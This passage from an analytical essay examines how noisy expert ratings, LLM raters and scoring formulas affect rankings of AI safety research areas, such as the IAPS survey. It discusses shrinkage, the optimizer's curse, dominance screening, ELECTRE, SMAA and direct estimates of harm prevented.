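When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every score in the Norwegian data for the reviewer's own average, however, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Stable differences in strictness may therefore be a minor problem among reviewers whom a funder has recruited and matched to applications. This finding is less reassuring for surveys in which people choose their own topics, because enthusiasm for a field is one reason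 to choose it.

O'Brien and colleagues reasonably hoped that asking everyone to rate areas within their expertise would make any bias more uniform across the list. If all specialists overrate their own fields equally, the ranking stays the same. But it may change if specialists in some fields are more optimistic than those in others, and we can't tell from the survey whether they are. They also found that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both criteria. They read this as broad optimism about what research can achieve, but people who mostly rated their own fields might be expected to find something there worth funding.

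The Delphi study allows a partial check on its specialists' severity ratings, because all its experts chose their top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th among top concerns but 20th on severity, as rated by specialists. The specialists may have used the scale more strictly, or known something the others didn't. The two questions also differ, since a person can worry most about a harm that is likely but not severe.

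### Language models as raters

A language model can rate every intervention on every criterion, so no ratings are missing, and it costs very little. The pandemic preparedness exercise compared its experts' priorities with ChatGPT's and treated the similarity as confirmation. The similarity is weak evidence, because a model trained on what health researchers write is likely to repeat their consensus, including any mistakes.

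Models can also be inconsistent. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had models rate summaries of texts on several qualities. The same model often gave different ratings when asked again. When it rated several qualities in one answer, the later ratings shifted towards the earlier ones, which resembles a halo effect. Newer models may be more consistent, but a consistent model can still repeat the same error. Averaging a hundred runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct errors that the model makes consistently.

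Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

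Shared errors undermine the Spearman–Brown formula. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of an average of *k* raters is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *k*),

which never falls below ρσ², however many raters there are. Take raters for whom real differences account for 30% of the variance and errors for 70%. With independent errors, 21 of them reach a reliability of 0.9. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, real differences make up only 45% of the variance in the average of 21, and no number of extra raters can raise this above 46%.

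An analyst who saw only the ratings would think the second panel was better. Its members share errors as well as insight, so their scores correlate at 0.65 instead of 0.3, and the Spearman–Brown formula would give their average a reliability of 0.97. The same arithmetic applies to human experts who have read the same papers or belong to the same school of thought.

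## How rater error changes the order

How far rater error moves an intervention in a ranking depends on the size of the errors, the formula and how many other interventions have similar scores.

### From ratings to scores

Suppose *n* people rate an intervention on one criterion and their ratings have a variance of *s*². The standard error of their average is *s* ÷ √*n*, which is roughly how far it is likely to be from a very large panel's average. If four people's ratings have a variance of 1, the standard error is 0.5.

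Let *I* and *T* be the large panel's averages for importance and tractability, and suppose the actual panel misses them by *a* and *b*. Its product score is

(*I* + *a*)(*T* + *b*) = *IT* + *Ta* + *Ib* + *ab*.

The last term is usually small enough to ignore. If the two errors are independent and have standard errors *u*ᵢ and *u*ₜ, then

standard error of *I* × *T* ≈ √(*T*²*u*ᵢ² + *I*²*u*ₜ²)

standard error of *I* + *T* = √(*u*ᵢ² + *u*ₜ²).

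Both follow from the law of propagation of uncertainty, which applies to any quantity calculated from several measured ones. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the full version in *Appendix A. Law of Propagation of Uncertainty* of its measurement guidance. For products, NIST's *Combining uncertainty components* uses percentages. Errors of 3% and 4% in two factors combine to an error of 5% in the result, because 3² + 4² = 5².

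When a score is the product of two criteria, an error on one is multiplied by the rating on the other. In the IAPS survey, "Access control and interface hardening" has an average importance of 4.75 and an average tractability of 2.75, each from four people. If one of them had rated tractability a point higher or lower, the score would change by 0.25 × 4.75, or 1.19. The same change to one importance rating would change the score by 0.25 × 2.75, or 0.69. By our calculation, the tractability change could put the area anywhere from 34th to 52nd, and the importance change anywhere from 40th to 49th. If the two criteria were added instead, either change would move the score by 0.25.

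The IAPS ranking is about as noisy overall whether the analyst multiplies the two averages or adds them, because product scores have larger errors than sums but are also further apart. For "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", the standard error is 70% of the standard deviation of all the scores if the analyst multiplies and 68% if the analyst adds. But if the ratings had equally large errors, multiplying would give the first-ranked area's score about twice the standard error of the last-ranked area's, because both of the first-ranked area's averages are about twice as high. The ceiling on the rating scale partly offsets this, since ratings close to 5 have less room to vary.

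### How far an area could move

The first-ranked area, on forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, has only three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one rater had answered 3 instead, the area's average importance would be 4.33, its score would be 18.42, and it would rank sixth. The standard error doesn't reflect this risk, because three identical ratings have a variance of zero and the formula therefore treats the importance average as exact.

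The formula works better for areas with more raters and some disagreement among them. We calculated approximate 95% intervals (the promise score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) for five of the areas whose variances O'Brien and colleagues published. The last column shows where each area would rank at either end of its interval if every other score stayed the same.

| Research area | Raters | Promise score | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
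|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents | 9 | 19.70 | 16.9 to 22.5 | 1 to 16 |
| Detecting and addressing previously unmeasured or latent capabilities | 16 | 18.59 | 17.0 to 20.2 | 3 to 16 |
| Multi-agent security | 6–7 | 18.29 | 15.5 to 21.1 | 2 to 24 |
| Datacenter security | 7 | 14.20 | 8.3 to 20.2 | 4 to 71 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 13.06 | 8.2 to 18.0 | 11 to 71 |

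For latent capabilities, the calculation is

√(4.25² × 0.38 ÷ 16 + 4.38² × 0.20 ÷ 16) ≈ 0.82,

which gives an interval of about 1.6 points on either side. No area had more raters, and few had raters who agreed so closely, yet it could rank anywhere from 3rd to 16th. Verifiable architectures also had more raters than most areas, but they disagreed so much that its interval covers most of the table.

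These intervals are probably too narrow. Six or seven raters are too few to estimate the variance precisely, and a more careful interval would be at least a quarter wider. The calculation also treats errors on the two criteria as independent, although the same people rated both. Weisstein's *Error Propagation* gives the formula with the covariance term that this calculation omits, which widens the interval when the errors tend to have the same sign. If raters who overrate importance also tend to overrate tractability, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the range for verifiable architectures becomes 6th to 73rd.

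Holding the other scores fixed is also unrealistic, because they have errors too. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) describes how to find a range of ranks for every institution so that all the ranges are correct at once with, say, 95% confidence. One way starts with Tukey's test, which compares every pair of institutions while limiting the chance of finding even one difference that isn't real. An institution's best possible rank is then one place below all the institutions significantly better than it, and its worst is one place above all the significantly worse ones.

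The 76 IAPS areas form 2,850 pairs, so a test of this kind requires a gap of roughly four standard errors instead of the usual two. Oversight of agents ranks 4th and verifiable architectures 45th, but their scores are only 2.3 standard errors apart. That gap would be convincing if a funder had planned to compare only those two areas, but not if the funder had searched the whole table for differences. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that reliably detecting small differences between average scores would take 100 or more reviewers per proposal.

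### Averaging before or after multiplying

Instead of multiplying the two averages, O'Brien and colleagues could have multiplied each person's two ratings and then averaged the products. The two methods are related by

mean of products = product of means + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the people who gave higher importance ratings also tended to give higher tractability ratings.

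Suppose one rater gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. Each criterion averages 3, so the product of means is 9. Each rater's own product is 5, so the mean of products is 5. If one rater had instead given 5 on both criteria and the other 1 on both, the product of means would still be 9, but the mean of products would be 13.

The better method depends on why the raters disagree. If their ratings are independent errors around the same true values, averaging first is better because it lets the errors cancel before they are multiplied. Averaging last would raise an area's score for having one enthusiastic rater and one harsh one, as in the second example.

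But the raters may have different problems in mind. One may read "robust AI architectures" as an easy engineering task of little value, while another reads it as a complete redesign of AI systems that would be valuable but hopeless on $10 million. In the first example, which fits this case, the product of 9 describes a moderately important and moderately tractable project. That matches neither rater's view, and 5 is a fairer summary. The 5 is also fairer if each rater describes a different way the world might be and the funder thinks both equally likely, because the expected value of the product is then the average of the two raters' products.

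The published table omits the covariances, but the variances limit how large they can be. For verifiable architectures, the mean of products could be anywhere from about 10.5 to 15.6, compared with a promise score of 13.06. With the other scores unchanged, verifiable architectures could rank anywhere from 61st to 24th. For latent capabilities, where raters mostly agreed, the two methods can differ by no more than 0.26 points.

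### The optimizer's curse

An overrated intervention is more likely to reach the top of a ranking than an underrated one, so errors don't cancel out there. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high on average. The winner's curse is a similar problem in auctions. When builders bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

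In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates of their value have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who believes it will be disappointed by that amount on average.

The disappointment shrinks as the true differences between the options grow, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the original simulation. These are some of the corrected figures for three options with evenly spaced true values.

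| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the original paper gave a disappointment of 0.22, less than half the correct figure.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate, not a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the intervention with the highest estimate is still the best choice, but the funder should expect less from it than the estimate. The overestimate matters when a funder uses it to decide how much to spend in total, or whether to spend at all.

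When some estimates are less reliable than others, choosing the option with the highest estimate can be a mistake. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects averaged zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Half were "grounded", with estimation errors that had a standard deviation of 50. The other half were "speculative", equally effective on average, but with errors that had a standard deviation of 200. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually because error had inflated it. Always choosing the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the charity with the highest estimate overall.

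The IAPS table contains a milder version of this mixture. Of the 76 ranked areas, 28 have only three or four ratings on each criterion, and these include the top three and the bottom three. By our calculation, the promise scores of those 28 areas have a standard deviation of 4.5, compared with 3.0 for the rest. Averages of fewer ratings are more likely to be extreme. If each rater of an area has a 60% chance of answering 5 and a 40% chance of answering 4, a large panel would average about 4.6. There is a 22% chance that three raters would all answer 5, giving a perfect average, but almost no chance that 16 would.

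Chance is probably not the whole explanation. All four areas of deep-learning theory are among the bottom nine, and each has exactly three ratings per criterion. The same three people may have rated all four. If so, the low scores could reflect either a real lack of promise or three harsh raters.

If new people rated these areas, we would expect the highest scores to fall, the lowest to rise, and the scores of areas with the fewest raters to change most. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can happen even if nobody's opinion of the research has changed.

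### Shrinking the scores

The usual correction is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards an average, and pulls harder if the score is less reliable. Smith and Winkler's version is

adjusted score = α × score + (1 − α) × average

α = 1 ÷ (1 + error variance ÷ variance of true values).

In titotal's simulation, α is 1 ÷ (1 + 50²/100²) = 0.8 for grounded charities and 1 ÷ (1 + 200²/100²) = 0.2 for speculative ones. Because the average is zero, the adjusted score is α times the estimate. A grounded charity with an estimate of 250 lives therefore scores 200, and a speculative one needs an estimate of 1,000 to match it. The choice between the top charity of each kind was right about 30% of the time using the original estimates and 75% of the time using the adjusted scores.

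For scores averaged over several raters, α is the reliability of the average. We assumed a single-rater reliability of 0.3, typical of grant review, and shrank the eight highest IAPS promise scores towards the mean of about 13.7. Where an area had different numbers of raters for the two criteria, we used the smaller number.

| Research area | Raters | Published score | α | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
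| Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents | 9 | 19.70 (4th) | 0.79 | 18.5 |
| Latent capabilities | 16 | 18.59 (6th) | 0.87 | 18.0 |
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 3 | 21.25 (1st) | 0.56 | 17.9 |
| Deception, scheming and persuasion | 4 | 20.19 (3rd) | 0.63 | 17.8 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 3 | 20.22 (2nd) | 0.56 | 17.4 |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 18.35 (7th) | 0.75 | 17.2 |
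| Cyber evaluations | 4 | 19.13 (5th) | 0.63 | 17.1 |
| Multi-agent security | 6 | 18.29 (8th) | 0.72 | 17.0 |

After the adjustment, oversight of agents moves from fourth to first, and the range of the eight scores shrinks from 3 points to 1.5. The published leader had three ratings for importance but four for tractability. Using four in the adjustment instead of three would raise its score to 18.5, tying it with oversight of agents.

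The new order depends on the assumed reliability. At a reliability of 0.1, latent capabilities would lead, because having 16 raters matters more when each one is unreliable. At 0.5, the published leader would stay ahead. O'Brien and colleagues could estimate the actual reliability from the individual answers.

The adjusted scores also depend on which average they are shrunk towards. Shrinking every area towards 13.7 treats an evaluation for biological weapons as a random draw from the whole list. The three ranked areas in its category average 19.85, and shrinking its score towards that figure would barely change it. This is reasonable if the category really is better than the others, but with so few raters, the category average is unreliable as well.

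titotal lists other obstacles. Nobody observes the true values, so the analyst has to infer their spread from estimates that already contain errors. If all the estimates share an error, it raises or lowers them together and affects the order less, so a correction that assumes independent errors goes too far. The shape of the distribution also matters. A few interventions that are truly far better than the rest make the curse weaker, while occasional huge errors make it stronger. And if a funder has already investigated the leading options more closely, some of the luck will have gone from their estimates.

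GiveWell, which uses cost-effectiveness estimates to recommend charities, does not explicitly correct for the curse, partly because of these difficulties. It argues that close scrutiny already reduces the problem. It also discounts some weak evidence directly. For example, it multiplies the estimated income gains from deworming by 0.13, because they depend almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal warns that applying a full correction as well would count some of the same luck twice, but doubts that scrutinising each charity separately is enough. An estimate that remains much less certain than another after equal scrutiny still has an unfair advantage.

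### Ranking by expected rank

Heyard and colleagues go a step further than shrinkage. Their method for the Swiss National Science Foundation estimates a range of plausible values for each proposal's true quality, after allowing for how strict each assessor is. It then ranks proposals by expected rank:

expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that each is better.

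If a proposal has a 30% chance of being worse than one rival and a 40% chance of being worse than another, its expected rank is 1.7. An uncertain proposal tends to get an expected rank near the middle because it has a real chance of being worse than many others.

In a simulation with a known true order, up to ten assessors rated each of 50 proposals. Ranking by simple averages had a mean squared error of 4.3, or a typical error of about 2.1 places. The simplest version of the new method reduced this to 3.7, or about 1.9 places. The gain is small, perhaps because most proposals had about the same number of ratings. The method might help more with a list as uneven as the IAPS one, where some areas had five times as many raters as others.

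The method also identifies where the data are insufficient to determine the order. Heyard and colleagues applied it to 14 fellowship proposals in medicine, of which the foundation could fund seven. Five were clearly above the funding line and five clearly below it, leaving four candidates for the last two places. They used 50% intervals to identify the unclear cases and describe this as a political choice to keep that group small, since wider intervals would have left more proposals undecided.

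### How much better than random?

A noisy ranking can still be much better than choosing at random. Because of shrinkage, a group of interventions that scores *d* points above average has a true advantage of about *rd*, where *r* is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that is real. A perfect ranking would pick a group of the same size with a true advantage of about √*r* × *d*, because the standard deviation of true values is √*r* times that of the scores. The noisy ranking therefore achieves about √*r* of the possible gain, which is 55% even when the reliability is only 0.3.

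We estimate that the IAPS promise scores have a reliability of about 0.6 if ratings of the same area typically have a variance of 1 and errors on the two criteria are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reliability falls to about 0.4. The next table shows the average score that a very large panel of similar experts would give to 15 areas chosen in three ways.

| How the funder chooses 15 areas | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.6 |
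|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| The published top 15 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
| The true top 15 | 16.8 | 17.5 |
| Share of the possible gain captured | 63% | 77% |

The published top 15 have an average score of 18.6, but a funder should expect the same 15 to score two or three points lower on average in a second survey. The list still provides most of the benefit that a perfect survey of the same experts would.

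Those experts may also be wrong. If a very large panel's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the harm that a grant would prevent, the ranking's gain over random choice, measured in harm prevented, would be about half what it would be with a perfect correlation. Nobody has measured that correlation. Random choice is also a low standard, since a funder without the survey would probably rely on advisers or on the applicants' records. titotal's simulation shows that a ranking that beats random choice can still do much worse than a simple rule, such as ignoring the least certain estimates.

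With a reliability of 0.6, the published order would be right for about 78% of randomly chosen pairs of areas. It is more likely to be right the further apart two areas are in the ranking, and for second and third place it is little better than chance. The cut-off for the fifteen "most promising" areas falls between two areas that both scored 17.00.

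## Methods that make rankings more reliable

Although scores can easily mislead, half a century of psychology research suggests that funders would usually rank interventions less reliably if they asked a few experts for an overall opinion instead.

### The evidence for crude formulas

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared experts' predictions with those of formulas that used the same information. The formulas were "improper", meaning that their weights were not chosen to fit the data. Dawes tested equal weights and, for each study, 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing in advance only whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

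| What they predicted | Experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

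Equal weights and random weights both beat the average expert every time, although the experts' 0.19 in the last row comes from only 23 students. In a fifth study, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, eccentricity and greyness. The experimenters had set the values by multiplying these qualities in pairs and adding the products. An equal-weight sum of the qualities still correlated at 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the people's estimates.

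Dawes argues that people know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula based on the features they had coded did.

The exact weights matter little unless the criteria are negatively correlated, because sums with quite different weights usually produce similar rankings. Fitted weights can even do worse than equal ones, because they partly reflect chance features of the sample. Dawes thought fitting might need as many as 15 or 20 cases per variable to be worthwhile. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes Daniel Kahneman's later summary that equal weights are likely to predict new cases as accurately as the weights that best fitted the original sample.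 Bishop and Trout argue that experts should sometimes use a simple formula instead of their own judgment, though they add that discovering the formula takes expertise.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

These results depend on two conditions. A higher rating on each criterion has to predict a better outcome, whatever the other ratings are. Researchers also need an outcome they can check, or they cannot know whether the formula works.

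Importance and tractability usually meet the first condition, but not always. One respondent to the IAPS survey worried that research in its top-ranked area, forecasting the abilities of larger models, could offset its safety benefits by advancing dual-use capabilities. If the harm outweighed the benefit, faster progress would make things worse, and a formula that rewarded tractability would raise the area's rank when it should lower it.

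The second condition mostly doesn't hold in AI safety, because nobody can look up how much harm a research area prevented. Dawes recommended formulas even when the outcome can't be measured, and gave the example of a university that might want to predict a graduate applicant's professional fulfilment 20 years later. This is reasonable, because experts who combine information badly when researchers can check their predictions are unlikely to do it better when researchers can't.

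But the studies support only the step of combining the ratings. Dawes's formulas mostly started from test scores, grades and other records, while the IAPS formula starts from opinions about the effects a funder wants to predict. No formula can correct a mistake that all the raters share. A funder therefore has good reason to keep the arithmetic simple and to spend the effort on the ratings and on how to report the result.

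The order of questions also matters. Dawes's most famous formula predicts marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) warns researchers to ask about happiness first, because counting may change how people answer that question. One woman in these studies decided to get divorced after seeing her totals. Raters who know how a team will combine their answers may likewise adjust each rating to get the total they want.

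### Removing dominated options

Dawes's account of a dispute in Denver shows that funders can reach a decision without agreeing on weights. The police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those qualities. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The winning bullet was better at stopping an attacker than the existing one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it.

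Equal weights mattered less than this suggests. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were undominated, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm and better on one. Any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.

By our calculation from O'Brien and colleagues' published table, only two of the 76 ranked areas are undominated, meaning that no other area scores at least as high on both criteria and higher on one. One is the top-ranked area, and the other is evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Every formula that rewards both criteria therefore ranks one of these two first.

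A funder who wants to support fifteen areas can safely drop an area only if at least fifteen others dominate it, since it then cannot reach the top fifteen under any such formula. This rule removes 48 areas and leaves 28. "Access control and interface hardening" remains despite ranking 44th, because only three areas dominate it.

The funder can publish the result as a partial order, which ranks some pairs of areas and leaves the others unranked. Access control is more important than "Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing" but less tractable, so neither ranks above the other. Unlike a score, a partial order stays the same when an analyst changes the averages but keeps them in the same order.

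Screening takes very little effort, but it ignores the error in average ratings. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had answered 3 instead of 5, four other areas would dominate it, and the undominated set would grow from two areas to three. A careful analyst would remove an option only if other options beat it by more than the likely error. Screening also becomes less useful with more criteria. If ratings on different criteria are independent, the chance that one option beats another on every criterion is 25% with two criteria but only 0.1% with ten.

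### Limiting compensation with outranking

Outranking methods such as ELECTRE fall between dominance, where a strength can never make up for a weakness, and a weighted sum, where it always can. In a simple version, one option outranks another if the criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight and it is not much worse on any criterion.

Suppose a funder rates two safeguards on effectiveness, ease of development and likely adoption, with equal weights. Safeguard P scores 5, 5 and 1, and safeguard Q scores 3, 3 and 4, so P has the higher total, 11 to 10. Now suppose the funder ranks one safeguard above the other only if the criteria favouring it carry at least 60% of the weight and it doesn't trail by more than two points on any criterion. P has two-thirds of the weight in its favour but trails by three points on adoption. Q has only a third of the weight in its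 favour. Neither outranks the other, so the funder has to find out whether anyone would adopt P.

Outranking is a good way to stop a high total from hiding a fatal flaw, but the team has to defend the 60% and two-point thresholds as well as the weights. It can also produce cycles. If the team needs only a veto, a minimum rating on each criterion is simpler.

Teams can check how much their choice of weights matters. *Multiple criteria decision analysis with the SRF-II method to compare hypotheses* (2020), a study of new uses for a historical building, applies ELECTRE with many sets of weights. For each pair of options, this gives the probabilities that one is preferred, that the two are about equal, and that they cannot be compared.

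### Trying many weights

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) uses the same idea to test a whole ranking. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random, ranks the options with each set and counts how often each option takes each place. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen introduced the method in *SMAA* (1998) for groups that have not stated their preferences. *SMAA-2* (2001) extended the analysis from first place to every rank.

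Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, define two of SMAA's main results: the rank acceptability index, which is the probability that an option takes a particular rank, and the pairwise winning index, which is the probability that it beats a particular rival. SMAA also reports the average of the weights that put each option first. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) calls this an "inverse perspective" because it starts from the option and works back to the weights that would justify choosing it.

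With two criteria, nobody needs a computer. Take three areas from the IAPS table and let the weight on importance, *w*, be anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Evaluation methodology leads confidential computing by 0.77 on tractability and trails by 0.43 on importance, so they tie when

0.43*w* = 0.77(1 − *w*), or *w* ≈ 0.64.

Below that weight, evaluation methodology comes first. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the full table.

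| Research area | Importance | Tractability | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Average *w* when first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 64% | 6% | 30% | 0.32 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15% | 85% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 21% | 9% | 70% | 0.90 |

An equal-weight sum would give only this order. The table also shows that confidential computing never comes last, and that access control comes first only if importance gets at least 79% of the weight. People who disagree about the ranking can then debate whether importance should count for that much.

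The 64% depends on treating every weight as equally likely, so it is not the probability that evaluation methodology is the best choice. If the funders agree that importance deserves at least half the weight, access control comes first in 42% of the remaining cases and evaluation methodology in 29%. Arcidiacono and colleagues therefore propose asking decision-makers to choose between pairs of options they know well, then giving more probability to weights close to those that fit their choices.

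We applied the method to all 76 areas and found that the choice of weights changes the top of the ranking fairly little. By our calculation, eleven of the published top fifteen stay in the top fifteen for every weight on importance from 30% to 70%. The other four, on multi-agent safety, language-model reasoning, evaluation methodology and AI control, drop out at one end of that range or the other.

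Varying only the weights can also give false confidence, because it ignores uncertainty in the ratings. The published leader comes first in 80% of weightings, even though only three people rated its importance. A full analysis also draws the ratings at random, within their margins of error. It can then report each option's confidence factor, which is the probability that the option comes first under the weights that favor it.

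*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) applied SMAA to the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries on seven criteria. The new ranking placed one country above another if it ranked higher more often under SMAA's random weightings. The United States, China and Singapore kept the top three places, but the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh, and about 30% of pairs of countries changed order. Moving 0.01 of the weight from operating environment to infrastructure was enough to make Canada and South Korea swap places.

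Campello and colleagues built their ranking from random weights, then called it more robust because it was closer than the published ranking to those produced by random weights of the same kind. Building it this way made that result almost certain. Their evidence shows that the published ranking depends on its weights, but it doesn't show that the new ranking is more accurate.

IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* tested the method on three drugs and found that the results are easy to read but harder to produce. A free R package by van Valkenhoef does the calculations, and a spreadsheet is enough for two or three criteria.

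### Publishing tiers instead of places

If the data can't separate second place from third, a funder can publish groups instead of a full ranking. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) lists two versions of SMAA: SMAA-TRI, which sorts options into classes, and SMAA-O, which handles ordinal ratings. A simpler approach is to choose a cut-off, estimate each intervention's chance of being above it and put the uncertain cases in a middle tier.

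The table sorts five IAPS areas with published variances into tiers. The cut-off is 17.00, the lowest of the fifteen published promise scores. An area goes in the upper tier if a very large panel would have at least a 90% chance of scoring it above 17.00, and in the lower tier if the chance is 10% or less. We assumed that errors are normally distributed and independent between the two criteria.

| Research area | Published rank | Chance of exceeding 17.00 | Tier |
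|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents | 4th | 97% | Upper |
| Detecting latent capabilities | 6th | 97% | Upper |
| Multi-agent security | 8th | 82% | Middle |
| Datacenter security | 34th | 18% | Middle |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45th | 6% | Lower |

Datacenter security shares a tier with an area ranked 26 places above it because its seven raters disagreed strongly. The funder can use a middle tier to identify areas where more ratings, or a conversation with the raters, could change the decision. Publishing each area's range of possible ranks beside its tier shows readers how uncertain the sorting is.

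Tiers still depend on arbitrary thresholds. With thresholds of 80% and 20%, multi-agent security would move to the upper tier and datacenter security to the lower one. Tiers also provide no order of priority for a funder who can afford only half of the upper tier. Instead of sorting the same ratings more finely, that funder needs better information about those few interventions.

Under UK government guidance, officials first sort options coarsely by rating them red, amber or green against critical success factors and discarding any that get a red. They use multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) only if no remaining option is clearly the best.

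### Comparing interventions with each other

Analysts can get better information by asking how many times more valuable one intervention is than another. The answers are ratios, so they have no ceiling, and the analyst doesn't have to invent the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree". Ratios can also be checked for consistency. Someone who values A at three times B, and B at four times C, should value A at twelve times C.

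Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to estimate how much difference nine grants had made relative to one another. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had made the grants four years earlier, so the researchers knew something about the results. They left out cost because the estimates can be divided by it afterwards.

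Researchers first made their estimates in two ways. They compared pairs of grants in an app, which turned their answers into a value for each grant. They also built a tree in which they compared similar grants with a reference grant, and the reference grants with one year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They gave 90% confidence intervals, and a researcher's two intervals for the same grant often did not overlap.

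The researchers then saw their two sets of results, made a best guess and discussed the grants for an hour. After that, their estimates mostly agreed, but the six final intervals for a $429,770 grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI varied widely. The narrowest ran from 48 to 90 and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000. On this scale, all nine grants together were worth about 100. One of the six was an 80% interval.

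These intervals all overlap, which is weak evidence of agreement because an interval from 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost anything. One person's range included negative values, while another's started at 48. Sempere treats the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy and acknowledges that social pressure could have caused it. Sempere had also given the researchers a briefing that included opinions about the grants, which may have anchored their estimates.

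Many researchers in the experiment thought that one grant accounted for most of the total value and that several were close to worthless. A five-point scale would have hidden these differences. In an early estimate, one researcher gave the Oxford grant 71% of the total value, 3.3 times as much as the next grant.

The exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. Sempere estimates that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff could evaluate the 300 to 1,000 grants that the effective altruism community makes each year. But Sempere recommends the method for rapid evaluation and finding disagreements, not for important decisions.

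A ratio is also unclear when people are comparing vaguely defined things. A reader commenting on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* objected to a question about improving AI policy by "5%". The reader thought that 32.5 good explanatory videos might achieve that under one interpretation, and that any clarification would "wildly swing" the answer.

### Estimating the harm prevented

For important decisions, Sempere prefers to estimate an intervention's effect directly, in a natural unit such as lives saved or reduction in existential risk. This removes several faults in scored rankings. The units determine whether to add or multiply the factors, and the funder doesn't have to weight importance against tractability.

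Sempere gives a quick example for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the group behind the Oxford grant. It assumes a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that DeepMind does it if it happens there. GovAI's work then raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying gives

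0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162,

or 16.2 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

Sempere's published answer is 8.1 basis points, which is what you get if you also multiply by the 50% starting chance. Sempere then replaces the single numbers with ranges and reports 52 basis points. By our calculation, the product of those ranges averages about 5.2 basis points, so the published figure seems to have a misplaced decimal point. As published, the estimate with ranges is about six times as high as the first estimate, but after both corrections it is about a third as high.

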